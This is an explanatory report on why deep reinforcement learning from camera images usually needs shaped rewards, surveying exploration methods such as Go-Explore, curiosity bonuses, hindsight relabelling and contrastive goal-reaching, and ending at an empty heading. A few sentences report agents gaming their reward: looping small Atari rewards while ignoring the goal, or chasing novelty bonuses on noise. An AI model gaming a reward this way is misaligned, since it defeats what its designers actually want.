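# Why deep reinforcement learning from camera images usually needs shaped rewards, and what can replace them

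## Learning from camera images and a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time. The agent tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts, without being shown the right action. In deep RL, a neural network chooses the actions or estimates their value, which lets the agent work from raw camera images instead of a hand-made list of object positions.

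When the only reward arrives at the end of a long task, an agent that sees only pixels often learns nothing, so engineers add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. The problem is still current. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward in many practical tasks as sparse, delayed, coarse or only an imperfect proxy for the goal.

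### States, observations and returns

Suppose a robot arm has to move six used cups from a table into a bin next to the table, while an overhead camera films both. If the robot picks a new movement ten times a second and a competent run takes two minutes, it makes 1,200 decisions per run. This number is the task's horizon.

The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, including where each cup is and how it lies, the robot's joint angles, and the position of the bin. The *observation* is what the agent receives, here a camera image, which can leave out much of the state. One cup may hide another, and a single still image cannot show whether a cup is rolling. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that one image can fit many different states, which may call for different actions. A common but partial remedy is to give the network the last few frames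 together.

An *action* is one command, say a small movement of the gripper plus "open" or "close". The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each action a probability. After every action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number $r_t$. What it tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now until the episode ends at step $T$:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

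The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The immediate reward counts in full, the next one is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17, so the agent gains slightly by finishing sooner. On a long task, the same discount shrinks the reward to almost nothing. For the cup robot, a reward of 1 after 1,200 steps is worth about six millionths at the start. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 increases that to about 0.30.

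### How reward changes a network

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, divides methods that don't use a model of the environment into two families. Value-based methods estimate how good each action is and derive the policy from those estimates. Policy-optimisation methods, with policy gradient as the standard example, adjust the policy directly.

In a value-based method such as Q-learning, the network outputs a number $Q(o, a)$ for each action $a$. This is its prediction of the return if the agent takes $a$ on seeing $o$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest number and now and then a random one. Each step yields a reward $r$ and a new observation $o'$, and training nudges the weights to shrink the squared error

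$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a') - Q(o, a)\big)^2$$

Reward enters this expression in only one place. The rest of the target is the network's own estimate of the value of what comes next. If all the estimates start at zero and every $r$ is zero, the error is zero and no weight changes. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 beyond the last one and $\gamma = 0.9$. Every update is zero until the agent first leaves the right end by chance. Value then spreads backwards from the reward, one square per episode: the last square gets 1, the square before it gets 0.9, and the first square gets 0.81.

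When every reward is zero, the agent has nothing to learn from, but its weights still change because a real network starts with small random guesses. The updates adjust these guesses to be more consistent with one another, which has nothing to do with cups. They may not even achieve that consistency. Murphy reproduces a classic counterexample by Leemon Baird in which all rewards are zero and the correct value of every state is zero, yet the weights grow without bound.

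A policy-gradient method skips the predictions. The network, with weights $\theta$, outputs a probability for each action. The agent plays out whole episodes, and training makes the actions in high-return episodes more likely. Writing $J$ for the expected return, the direction of change is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big(G_0 \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big)$$

The sum is the change in weights that would make the actions just taken more probable, and the return $G_0$ scales it. When the return is zero in every episode, every term is zero and the policy doesn't change. Because this estimate is very noisy, practitioners usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, so that only better-than-usual episodes make their actions more probable. A baseline doesn't help here because it is learned from the same returns, so after some initial noise it settles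 at zero too. The update treats an episode in which the robot dropped five cups in the bin the same as one in which it moved no cups, because both return zero.

### Three rewards for one table

A *sparse* reward is zero almost everywhere. For the cup robot the natural one is also the *task reward*, the one that expresses what the designer wants:

$$r_t^{\text{task}} = 1 \text{ if all six cups are in the bin after step } t, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

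The episode ends on success, so the robot can collect the 1 only once.

A *dense* reward varies at most steps. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a standard one for Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm: the distance from the tip of the arm to its target, plus a small cost for effort. Carried over to the table, with distances $d$ in metres, it might read

$$r_t^{\text{dense}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} d(\text{cup}_i, \text{bin}) \;-\; 0.5\, d(\text{gripper}, \text{nearest cup outside the bin}) \;-\; 0.01\, \lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

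The middle term is included because no cup gets closer to the bin until the gripper has reached one. With this term, even the robot's first random movement raises or lowers the reward slightly.

A *shaped* reward keeps the task reward and adds terms to speed up learning:

$$r_t^{\text{shaped}} = r_t^{\text{task}} + 0.1 \times (\text{cups that entered the bin at step } t) + 0.02 \times (\text{1 if the gripper has just lifted a cup})$$

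Not everyone uses "shaped" in the same way. Irpan calls the forward speed of a simulated runner a shaped reward because it rises as the runner does better, although there is no separate task reward. Under the definitions in this report, that reward is dense but not shaped.

The three formulas require different amounts of knowledge. The sparse one requires a single yes-or-no judgement. The dense one requires the position of every cup at every step, which is available in a simulator but not from a camera. Such information is called *privileged state*. Irpan says simulated tasks are popular partly because rewards are much easier to write when the position of every object is known. The shaped one requires a judgement about what counts as progress and how much to reward it. The 0.1 and 0.02 above are guesses. Adding a reward term of a certain form provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but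 these two bonuses do not have that form.

Researchers are still working on how to learn from the yes-or-no judgement alone. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) is one recent attempt, and it reviews earlier work on dense rewards, including those that engineers wrote by hand and those learned from human videos and robot demonstrations.

### The Atari agents

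Deep RL from pixels became famous for results in a setting where nobody had to write any of these formulas. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) had turned the games of the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, into a common test platform. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026), most people in the field at the time thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games.

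In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used Q-learning to train a network on seven Atari games. Its input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and it had one output for each joystick action. The reward was the change in the game's score, clipped to +1, 0 or −1 so that the same settings would work for every game. After 10 million frames per game, the agent beat earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human on three. Murphy credits Lange and Riedmiller (2010) with the first deep RL agent to learn from pixels. They first trained a network to compress the images, then learned values from the compressed version. Mnih and colleagues showed that a single network could learn to process images and choose actions together, from reward alone.

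Two years later the same laboratory, DeepMind, reported results on 49 games. According to Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, the improved agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), outperformed previous machine-learning methods on 43 of the games and exceeded 75% of a professional human player's level on more than half.

Frequent scores were a major reason for this. Mnih and colleagues also measured a player that presses buttons at random, and it averaged 179 points in Space Invaders, 110 in Seaquest and 1.2 in Breakout, so an untrained agent received rewards in its first few games. In Pong the random player averaged −20.4, losing almost every point, but each lost point is also a signal, and the rare point won stands out against it. The racing game Enduro fits this explanation less well, because random play averaged 0 and the trained agent still reached 470, against the human's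 368. This is probably because a half-trained network favours one button for long stretches, and holding down the accelerator overtakes cars while random presses do not. If so, an agent may still find the reward in a game where random play scores 0.

The games also came with a score to use as the reward. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) describes most of the games as short, with a score that can serve as a reward "without issue". The platform reads the score from the console's memory, so the agent's designers did not have to define success or recognise it in an image. In effect, the game designers had shaped the reward decades earlier, when they gave points for each alien or brick to keep people playing. However, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that in some games an agent can maximise its score by looping through small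 rewards while ignoring what a human would take to be the goal.

Experience was also easy to collect, because the games ran in an emulator. According to Irpan, a much-improved 2017 version of DQN needed about 83 hours of play per game to reach the typical human level. Collecting that much experience with a robot arm and real cups would be a serious burden.

Even with all this help, the 2013 agent did badly on some games. It scored 1,705 in Seaquest against the human's 28,010, and 1,952 in Q\*bert against 18,900. Mnih and colleagues attributed the gap to the need for strategies that extend over long time scales.

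### The argument for shaping

A table of used cups keeps no score. The usual case for shaping starts from that difference and runs in four steps.

1. **An agent learns only from reward it meets.** This follows from the two update rules above. It holds for an agent trained on reward and nothing else; a network that also learns to predict the next image, for instance, has another source of information.

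2. **Undirected trial and error rarely meets a sparse reward on a long task.** A robot that moves at random may well knock a cup over. It will practically never put six of them in a bin. How rare "rarely" is depends on the task and on how the agent explores, and a handful of Atari games with distant first points became the standard place to measure it.

3. **Images remove structure that would let rare rewards go further.** The state of the cup table fits in a few dozen numbers, while the input to the 2013 Atari network had 28,224. An agent that works from pixels has to discover what a cup is from the same few rewards that are supposed to teach it what to do with one. The two difficulties can come apart, though. Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, measured them separately in the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark,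 by giving agents pictures with the objects already labelled and, in other runs, by randomly withholding rewards. Relative to the rest of the set, eight games were hard to see and three were hard to learn from thinned-out reward. Only one, a maze game, was both.

4. **So someone must supply a denser signal, or something other than reward must do the work.** The denser signal can be a formula like the ones above, or a reward learned from examples of people doing the task. The alternatives to reward include demonstrations to copy, a learned world model that predicts what an action will lead to, and a planner that chooses among ready-made skills such as "pick up the cup". Under any of them, the robot still has to get from somewhere the fact that the cups belong in the bin.

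## Why trial and error rarely finds a distant reward

Undirected trial and error rarely finds a sparse reward on a long task. A standard illustration is the combination lock. In the version in the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the agent starts at one end of a chain of states. In each state, the right action moves it one state along and a wrong action leads to a dead end. The only reward is at the far end of the chain.

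With $A$ actions to choose from, $H$ steps and one correct sequence, an agent that acts at random opens the lock with probability

$$P = A^{-H}$$

and needs $A^H$ attempts on average. Four actions and 16 steps give $4^{16} = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296$, or about 4.3 billion attempts. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and plays out all 16 steps each time would need about 218 years. And 16 steps is short, since the cup robot makes 1,200 decisions per run.

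Q-learning with occasional random actions does no better, because until the agent first opens the lock, it has not learned any good actions to take between the random ones. According to the textbook, the reward such an agent misses while learning grows exponentially with $H$.

If the agent instead gets a small reward for every correct step, it can keep the actions that earned a reward and vary only the next one. With four actions, it makes 1.5 wrong guesses per position on average, and each wrong guess uses up one attempt. It opens the lock after about 25 attempts (16 × 1.5, plus the one that succeeds) and never needs more than 49. A neural network would need more attempts, because it does not memorise a correct action after one example, but the comparison is still between tens of attempts and billions.

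A teacher can similarly reduce the number of samples needed without changing the reward, by starting with a short lock and lengthening it. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on searching for the shapes of molecules, analyzes this approach for a lock with two actions per step. The number of samples needed to solve locks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on up to $T$ grows roughly as $T^3$, while random exploration of the full lock takes on the order of $2^T$ samples. This approach requires someone to supply the shorter locks.

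### Finding a reward and tracing its cause

The only difficulty in opening the lock is exploration, the search for actions that lead to reward. Once the lock is open, the agent doesn't have to work out which of its 16 actions were right, because all of them were. No other sequence works.

Credit assignment, working out which earlier actions caused a reward, can fail even when exploration is easy. Suppose a robot presses one of four buttons, moves its arm for 1,199 steps that don't affect the outcome, and then receives a reward of 1 if it pressed the right button. Random actions succeed one time in four. But a policy-gradient update makes all 1,200 actions in a successful episode more probable. The effects of the irrelevant actions cancel out only over many episodes, and because the same weights produce every action, their noise obscures the signal from the button press. Learning would take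 very roughly a thousand times as many episodes as it would if the reward came straight after the button press. Q-learning also struggles, because the reward's value has to pass back through 1,199 predictions, and discounting leaves almost none of it by the time it reaches the button press.

In a long task with one reward at the end, the reward is usually both delayed and rare, so the two problems are easy to confuse. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives an example in which the reward is delayed but not rare. A lock counts the correct steps before the first mistake, and the agent receives the total as its reward only at the end. With four actions to choose from at each step, a quarter of random attempts earn some reward, and all of those began with the right action. The agent can therefore learn the first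 step from a handful of attempts, then the second, and so on.

How hard a reward is to find depends much less on how late it comes than on whether failed attempts receive different rewards. A robot that gets 1 for putting six cups in a bin but 0 for five gets no reward for partial progress. A reward equal to the number of cups in the bin would make learning considerably easier, even if it also came only at the very end.

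### When the count overstates the problem

The figure $A^{-H}$ applies only when exactly one sequence succeeds, which is true of few real tasks. Suppose the cup robot has six ready-made skills, one for putting each cup in the bin. If it had to clear the cups in one fixed order, a random sequence of six choices would succeed once in 46,656 attempts. If any order will do, 720 of those sequences succeed, or about one in 65. If choosing a cup that is already in the bin only wastes a turn, the robot can keep going until it clears the table on its first attempt, which takes about 15 random choices on average.

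Being able to undo mistakes matters as much as having many solutions. In a corridor 16 steps long, an agent that moves forward or back at random reaches the end after 272 moves on average, because a wrong move sets it back only one step. A lock of the same length with two actions takes 65,536 attempts. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) formalizes this kind of observation by deriving structural properties of a task that limit how much experience Q-learning needs when it explores purely at random.

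The cup table is still hard. A cup that rolls off the edge and breaks is a dead end, as in the lock example. The six skills also leave out most of what the robot has to learn, since a robot that chooses small gripper movements has to discover how to make each grasp.

### The effective horizon

If counting sequences is misleading, some better measure of difficulty is needed, and Laidlaw and colleagues propose one. They start from a deliberately simple learning algorithm. To choose an action, it tries every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions. It follows each sequence with random play to the end of the episode, repeats this $m$ times, and averages the returns. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. Over a task of $T$ steps this costs $T^2 A^k m$ steps of experience, which one can rewrite as $T^2 A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$ with

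$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k \big(k + \log_A m_k\big)$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of repeats that gives the algorithm an even chance of finding the best policy. This exponent is the *effective horizon*. Roughly, it is how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively before random play can tell it the rest.

For the 16-step lock, looking one step ahead hardly helps. Even after the right first action, random play opens the lock only once in $4^{15}$ tries, so the effective horizon is about 16, the same as the real one. With a reward for each correct step, the effective horizon shrinks to a small number that barely depends on the length of the lock, even if those rewards are added up and given only at the end. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case count exceeds $10^{25}$ steps of experience, but the effective horizon is at most 10.2, and two standard deep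 RL algorithms solve the task in under 1.5 million steps.

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state and transition in 155 deterministic tasks (67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds). They ran DQN and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on each task for five million steps. PPO found the best policy in 95 of the tasks.

The most surprising finding is how little foresight many of these tasks need. In 104 of the 155, an agent that always picks the action after which *random* play does best is already acting optimally. PPO solved 77% of those tasks and only 29% of the rest. The effective horizon generalises this property, and it predicted PPO's results well:

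| Predictor of PPO's learning time | Rank correlation with actual time | Typical error | Accuracy in predicting success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count of all action sequences | 0.24 | factor of 72 billion | 63% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | factor of 31 | 86% |

An accuracy of 63% is barely better than guessing "success" every time, which would be right for 61% of the tasks. For DQN, the effective horizon's correlation was 0.74. The effective horizon also correlated, less strongly, with how much a shaped reward changed the learning time.

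This is good evidence that the exponential count is generally the wrong concern, and that deep RL does well mainly where random play already gives useful information. However, computing the measure requires a full map of the task, and the measure ignores generalisation, the ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one. The first version, from 2023, also covers only deterministic tasks with a fixed list of actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends it to tasks that involve chance.

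Nobody can draw up such a map for a robot arm and six cups, but a cruder check is to act at random and count the successes. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) did this in *A Single Goal is All You Need* for three simulated robot-arm tasks: putting a lid on a box, moving a block to another bin, and inserting a peg in a hole. In each, 600,000 random episodes produced no successes. These tasks involve only one object and about 125 steps, so the second premise looks right for robot manipulation.

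### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known Atari test of whether trial and error can find a distant reward was *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves through a series of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding traps. According to *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), a player must get hundreds of actions exactly right between one reward and the next. Standard deep RL agents scored 2,500 points or fewer and never finished the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames of experience, or more than eleven years of play at normal speed. In *Pitfall!*, where 32 treasures are spread over 255 rooms and many actions lose points, agents learned to stand still or move around near the start.

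The usual remedy at the time was a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It helped, but the best such agents got stuck at an average of about 11,500 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first, *detachment*, occurs because an agent uses up the bonus as it explores. If it leaves one promising region for another, no bonus remains along the way back, and the network may have forgotten the route. The second, *derailment*, occurs because the agent keeps adding random actions while it tries to return to a distant place, and one bad jump ends the attempt.

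Their algorithm, Go-Explore, deals with both directly. It shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 grid with a few shades of grey and treats screens that shrink to the same picture as one "cell". It keeps an archive of every cell it has reached, with the best route to each. Then it repeats a short loop:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, preferring those that seem promising, for instance because the agent has rarely visited them.
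2. Return to it by loading a saved state of the emulator, with no playing involved.
3. Take random actions from there for up to 100 steps, usually repeating the previous action.
4. Add any new cells, and any better routes to old ones.

The result is a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves the same way every time. The algorithm then trains a neural network to play well despite random disturbances. The network starts near the end of a recorded route, and its starting point moves back towards the beginning as it improves.

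Much of the method's success comes from loading saved states. In the lock example, this lets the agent save its progress after every new position. The search does not have to repeat 15 correct actions to try the sixteenth, so the expected numbers of tries for each step add up instead of multiplying. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) also describes a version trained to play its way back to each cell. It still did very well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, although the researchers had defined the cells by hand from the room, the player's position, the level and the keys.

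A successor method, from *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026), keeps no archive. It runs many copies of the game in parallel, each taking mostly random actions. When a copy dies, it restarts from the state of the surviving copy with the highest score or, if scores are tied, the one with the least familiar screen.

| Player | Mean score on *Montezuma's Revenge* | Special help |
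| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep RL without a bonus | 2,500 or less | none |
| Average human | 4,753 | none |
| Best earlier agent, as of 2020 | 11,618 | curiosity bonus |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 43,791 | saved states |
| Go-Explore, playing its way back | 97,728 | hand-defined cells |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | saved states |
| Go-Explore, hand-defined cells | 1,731,645 | saved states and hand-defined cells |

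The last score is above the human world record of 1.2 million, so the game is no longer an obstacle for AI. The results are mixed evidence on whether shaping is needed. The agents succeeded without added rewards for keys or doors, but most of them could jump back to any earlier moment in the game, which a physical robot can't do after dropping a cup.

Go-Explore also works on simulated robots. Ecoffet and colleagues had an arm pick up an object and place it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, with a reward only for the right shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore solved all four versions, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials. Its cells came from the simulator's internal state and recorded where the gripper was, whether it was touching or grasping the object, and how far the doors and latches had moved. The researchers therefore had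 to decide that grasps and latches matter, which is much of what a designer of shaped rewards decides, but they didn't have to choose a reward value for each.

The 2026 work also needed this kind of help, but less of it. Mhammedi and Cohan trained a simulated 24-joint hand to open a door, drive a nail and move a ball to a target, with final policies that take only camera images as input. Success rates were between 95% and 100%, and the two believe they are the first to do this from sparse rewards without demonstrations. During the search, however, the hand received one extra point for first touching the handle, hammer or ball, and a copy that lost contact counted as dead.

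### Can better exploration replace shaping?

The main objection to the case for shaping is that the agent fails because it explores badly, not because the reward is sparse. Acting at random is about the worst way to search, and an agent that searched sensibly would find the sparse reward without shaping.

The objection is correct for the lock. An older algorithm called R-MAX treats every untried action as if it led to the highest possible reward, so it tries everything once. In a deterministic task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps per attempt, it needs at most $S \times A \times T$ steps. The 16-step lock has 4 actions and 18 states, counting the two kinds of ending, so R-MAX needs at most 18 × 4 × 16 = 1,152 steps, or 72 attempts, with no added reward.

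This works because the lock has few states and the agent can recognise each one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if every wrong action opened a new branch that looked as promising as the right one, no algorithm could do much better than trying half of all the action sequences. Clearing six cups from a table is closer to the second case, because every nudge of a cup creates an arrangement the robot has never seen, and almost none of these arrangements are closer to an empty table.

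**Curiosity bonuses** bring the idea of R-MAX to neural networks. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common form

$$\bar r_t = R^{\text{E}}_t + \beta R^{\text{I}}_t$$

where $R^{\text{E}}$ is the task reward, $R^{\text{I}}$ is the bonus for novelty and $\beta$ is a weight that engineers usually set by hand. The bonus may be $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a state the agent has visited $N$ times. With images, where exact repeats are rare, a popular choice is random network distillation (RND). One network learns to imitate the outputs of a second network whose weights are random and fixed, and it imitates badly on images unlike those it has trained on, so its error serves as a measure of novelty.

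PPO with RND does fairly well on locks, but not consistently. In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021), where observations contained irrelevant noise, it opened only the locks of length 5 and 10, while a method designed for such noise opened locks of every length tested. *PC-PG* (2020) used a deceptive lock that gave a small penalty for each correct step and none for giving up. PPO with RND succeeded on it about half the time.

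Exploration bonuses have worked less well in robot manipulation. In the shelf task, an agent with a bonus for new cells never reached the reward in a billion frames. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. RND can also keep treating pure noise as novel, as Mhammedi and Cohan note, so an agent may keep earning bonuses for watching a flickering screen indefinitely. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, argue that mixing bonuses with the task reward makes credit assignment unstable. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these bonuses are often a form of reward shaping and can bias the agent towards a worse policy. That weakens the objection, at least for this family of methods, because the designer no longer describes the task but still adds terms to the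 reward and tunes their weights.

**Hindsight relabelling** lets an agent learn from failed episodes. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) trains a policy that takes a goal as an extra input. The method stores each failed episode twice, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and once with a goal it happened to reach. If a robot pushes a box to the wrong place, the second copy serves as an example of how to push a box to that place.

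*Hindsight Experience Replay* illustrates the problem with a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent is penalised at every step until the row matches a target. DQN alone solved the task with up to 13 bits, which gives 8,192 possible rows. With relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the target, DQN solved it with up to 50 bits, or about $10^{15}$ rows. The paper argues that a curiosity bonus would not have achieved this, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to explore.

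They then trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The learning algorithm alone failed at all three tasks. Adding a count-based bonus produced some progress on sliding only, while adding relabelling let it solve all three almost perfectly. The experiment also supports the objection in another way, because the simple shaped rewards they tried, based on the distance between object and target, failed on every task. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push would reduce its reward.

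Relabelling has a blind spot, however: it can teach only about outcomes that occur. To get the lifting task to work, Andrychowicz and colleagues began half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task without that head start, and relabelling alone always failed. If the box never leaves the table, every relabelled goal lies on the table. (The original team later found that they could drop the head start by placing some of the goals on the table, so that the agent could work up from easy goals to hard ones.)

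The method also needs a way to tell which goal a given state achieves. This is trivial when a simulator supplies exact object positions. For a real robot, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the box's position from a camera. The policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in five of five after they retrained it with noise added to the positions.

**Contrastive goal-reaching** is the most serious challenge to the need for shaping. The user supplies one example of the finished state, with no reward or easier goals. Liu and colleagues train two networks, one to summarise the current state and action as a vector $\phi(s,a)$ and the other to summarise a possible future state as a vector $\psi(s_f)$. Training makes the product $\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f)$ large when $s_f$ came later in the same episode, and small when $s_f$ is drawn at random from other experience.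 The policy then picks the actions with the largest product for the goal. The agent aims for the one hard goal in every episode, even before it has learned how to reach it.

The agent learned to move its hand, then to push the object, then to pick it up, all before its first success, although Liu and colleagues had expected it to explore very poorly. On the three arm tasks that random play never solved in 600,000 episodes, the agent first succeeded after 3,197 episodes for the lid, 9,329 for the block and 15,895 for the peg, averaged over runs. In the same tests, a standard algorithm with a hand-written dense reward and one that combined a sparse reward with relabelling both rarely reached the goal.

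They could not explain why it worked. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that it works because the agent behaves as if it were rewarded for being in states whose vectors resemble the goal's. At the start of training, every state's vector resembles the goal's. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, the vectors for those places become less like the goal's, so unvisited places become the most attractive. After the first success, the vectors for states along the successful route become more like the goal's, and the agent settles on that route. To test this explanation, Bastankhah and colleagues gave one patch of a maze the same vector as the goal. The agent kept making detours into that patch, even in episodes where it later reached the real goal.

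If that account is right, the fourth step of the argument for shaping needs correcting, because the agent generates the dense signal it learns from and nobody has to write it. This works only when the task is to reach a state that someone can show the agent. Bastankhah and colleagues studied only tasks of that kind and give no guarantee of how much experience the agent needs. When Liu and colleagues set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed towards it and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. Household tasks also fit this format awkwardly. Benchmarks such as BEHAVIOR-1K define success as a list of conditions, and countless arrangements of six cups in a bin could meet them, so the user would have to pick one arrangement as the example.

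The plain version of the method failed on longer tasks, but a recent extension can handle some of them. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses the learned vectors to place waypoints between the current state and the goal, with more waypoints when the goal is far away and fewer as the agent gets close. The agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes by applying forces to the cubes directly, and of five cubes with a gripper. Two curiosity methods, including RND, never succeeded at the eight-cube task in a billion steps. The agent also made little progress on that task when the number of waypoints was fixed.

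Stacking eight cubes without a shaped reward is harder in some ways than the task with six cups in a bin. But the training took a great deal of simulated experience, and the agent got the position of every cube directly from the simulator. Park and colleagues have not yet tried the method with camera images or on a real robot.

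## What learning from images adds to the difficulty

An agent that acts at random makes no use of its observations. Its chance of getting six cups into a bin is the same whether it receives a camera image or a list of exact positions. So images can't be the reason why undirected trial and error rarely meets a distant reward. They make learning harder in other ways, and a rough formula shows where they enter:

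$$\text{computing time} \approx \frac{1}{p} \times n \times c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an early attempt succeeds, $n$ is the number of successes the network needs before its behaviour improves, and $c$ is the computing time for one attempt. Images raise $n$ because the network must also use those successes to learn to interpret the images. They raise $c$ because a simulator must render every image and a larger network must process it.

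The formula leaves out two more problems. The same image can come from several situations that require different actions. Outside a simulator, the reward also has to be computed from camera images, because the program has no direct access to the cups' positions.

### The same tasks with and without pixels

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) came closest to a direct test in *GridToPix*, where they trained agents on three simulated tasks. In the navigation task, an agent must reach given coordinates in a building it has never seen. In the furniture task, two agents together carry an object through a room to a target. In the football task, three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper.

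Each task came in two versions with matching moves. In the visual version, the agents received rendered images. In the other, which the researchers call a gridworld, they received information about the environment directly. The navigation gridworld provided a top-down map of walls and free floor with the goal marked. The furniture gridworld provided a stack of such maps, which also showed the object and the other agent, and the football gridworld provided a list of relative positions.

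Each agent trained with one of two rewards. The terminal reward was given only for success, though in the furniture task it also included small penalties for wasted or failed moves. The shaped reward also gave credit for progress, such as shortening the remaining path to the goal.

| Task and reward | Learned from images | Learned in the gridworld | Images, with a gridworld teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
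| Navigation, shaped | 79.0% | 97.5% | 86.4% |
| Navigation, terminal | 0.2% | 94.2% | 81.8% |
| Furniture, shaped | 58.4% | 76.3% | 62.0% |
| Furniture, terminal | 0.8% | 56% | 24.6% |
| Football, shaped (average score) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Football, terminal (average score) | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

In navigation, removing the progress reward lowered the gridworld agent's performance by 3 percentage points and the image agent's by 79. Agents could learn from images or without the progress reward, but they failed when they had to do both. The pattern was the same in football. It is less clear in the furniture task, because the gridworld agent also lost 20 points without the progress reward.

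The failed agents had settled into simple behaviors. Even the best of 15 training configurations produced a navigation agent that chose "stop" as its first action. The football agents often shot from too far out or passed the ball off the pitch.

The last column of the table comes from the method the paper is named after. As a visual agent moves around the visual world, the simulator translates its situation into the gridworld. The trained gridworld agent picks the action it would take there, and training makes the visual agent more likely to pick the same one. Early on, the visual agent mostly carries out the gridworld agent's choices. Later it follows its own, so training also teaches it how to recover from its mistakes. After training, it works from images alone.

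The visual agent that reached 82% in navigation had the same network as the one that reached 0.2%, so the images hold enough information and the network is large enough. The gridworld agent learned from the terminal reward, so that reward is not too rare to learn from. Training failed when the agent had to learn both vision and planning from one occasional signal. Jain and colleagues suspect that the two interfere, because the planning part of the network has to keep adapting while the vision part is still changing. Their experiment is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that a few successes carry too little information to train a vision network.

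The gridworld agents also had a top-down map, which shows what is behind a wall, while a camera at eye level does not. Jain and colleagues trained these agents almost until they stopped improving, but trained the visual agents for a fixed number of steps (50 million in navigation). They call the gridworld scores only a loose upper bound. Some of the gap between the first two columns therefore comes from the visual agents' missing information and limited training, not from the difficulty of learning to see.

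### Other ways to separate seeing from acting

If agents struggle because they must learn both to see and to act from the same reward signal, training the vision network another way should help where seeing is the hard part. Govindarajan and colleagues tested this in the Procgen games, which they had already sorted by whether the images or the rewards made them difficult. They trained a network without rewards to predict each frame from the one before, which taught it to pick out moving objects. Agents that used this network improved in the games with difficult images but showed no overall benefit in the others.

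A robot designer can go further and reuse an existing policy without retraining it. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) freezes an expert policy that works from exact state and trains a model only to estimate the missing parts of that state from camera images. The frozen expert then acts on the estimate. GridToPix instead trains a new policy to copy its teacher's actions, so the visual agent has to relearn control as well.

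*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists two weaknesses of copying a teacher that knows more. The teacher may act on facts that the student can't see, and small copying errors can add up until the student is in a situation it can't recover from. A more basic obstacle for the cup robot is that all of these teachers must first learn the task from privileged state, and nobody knows how to do that when the reward is sparse and the task is long.

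### What a single image leaves out

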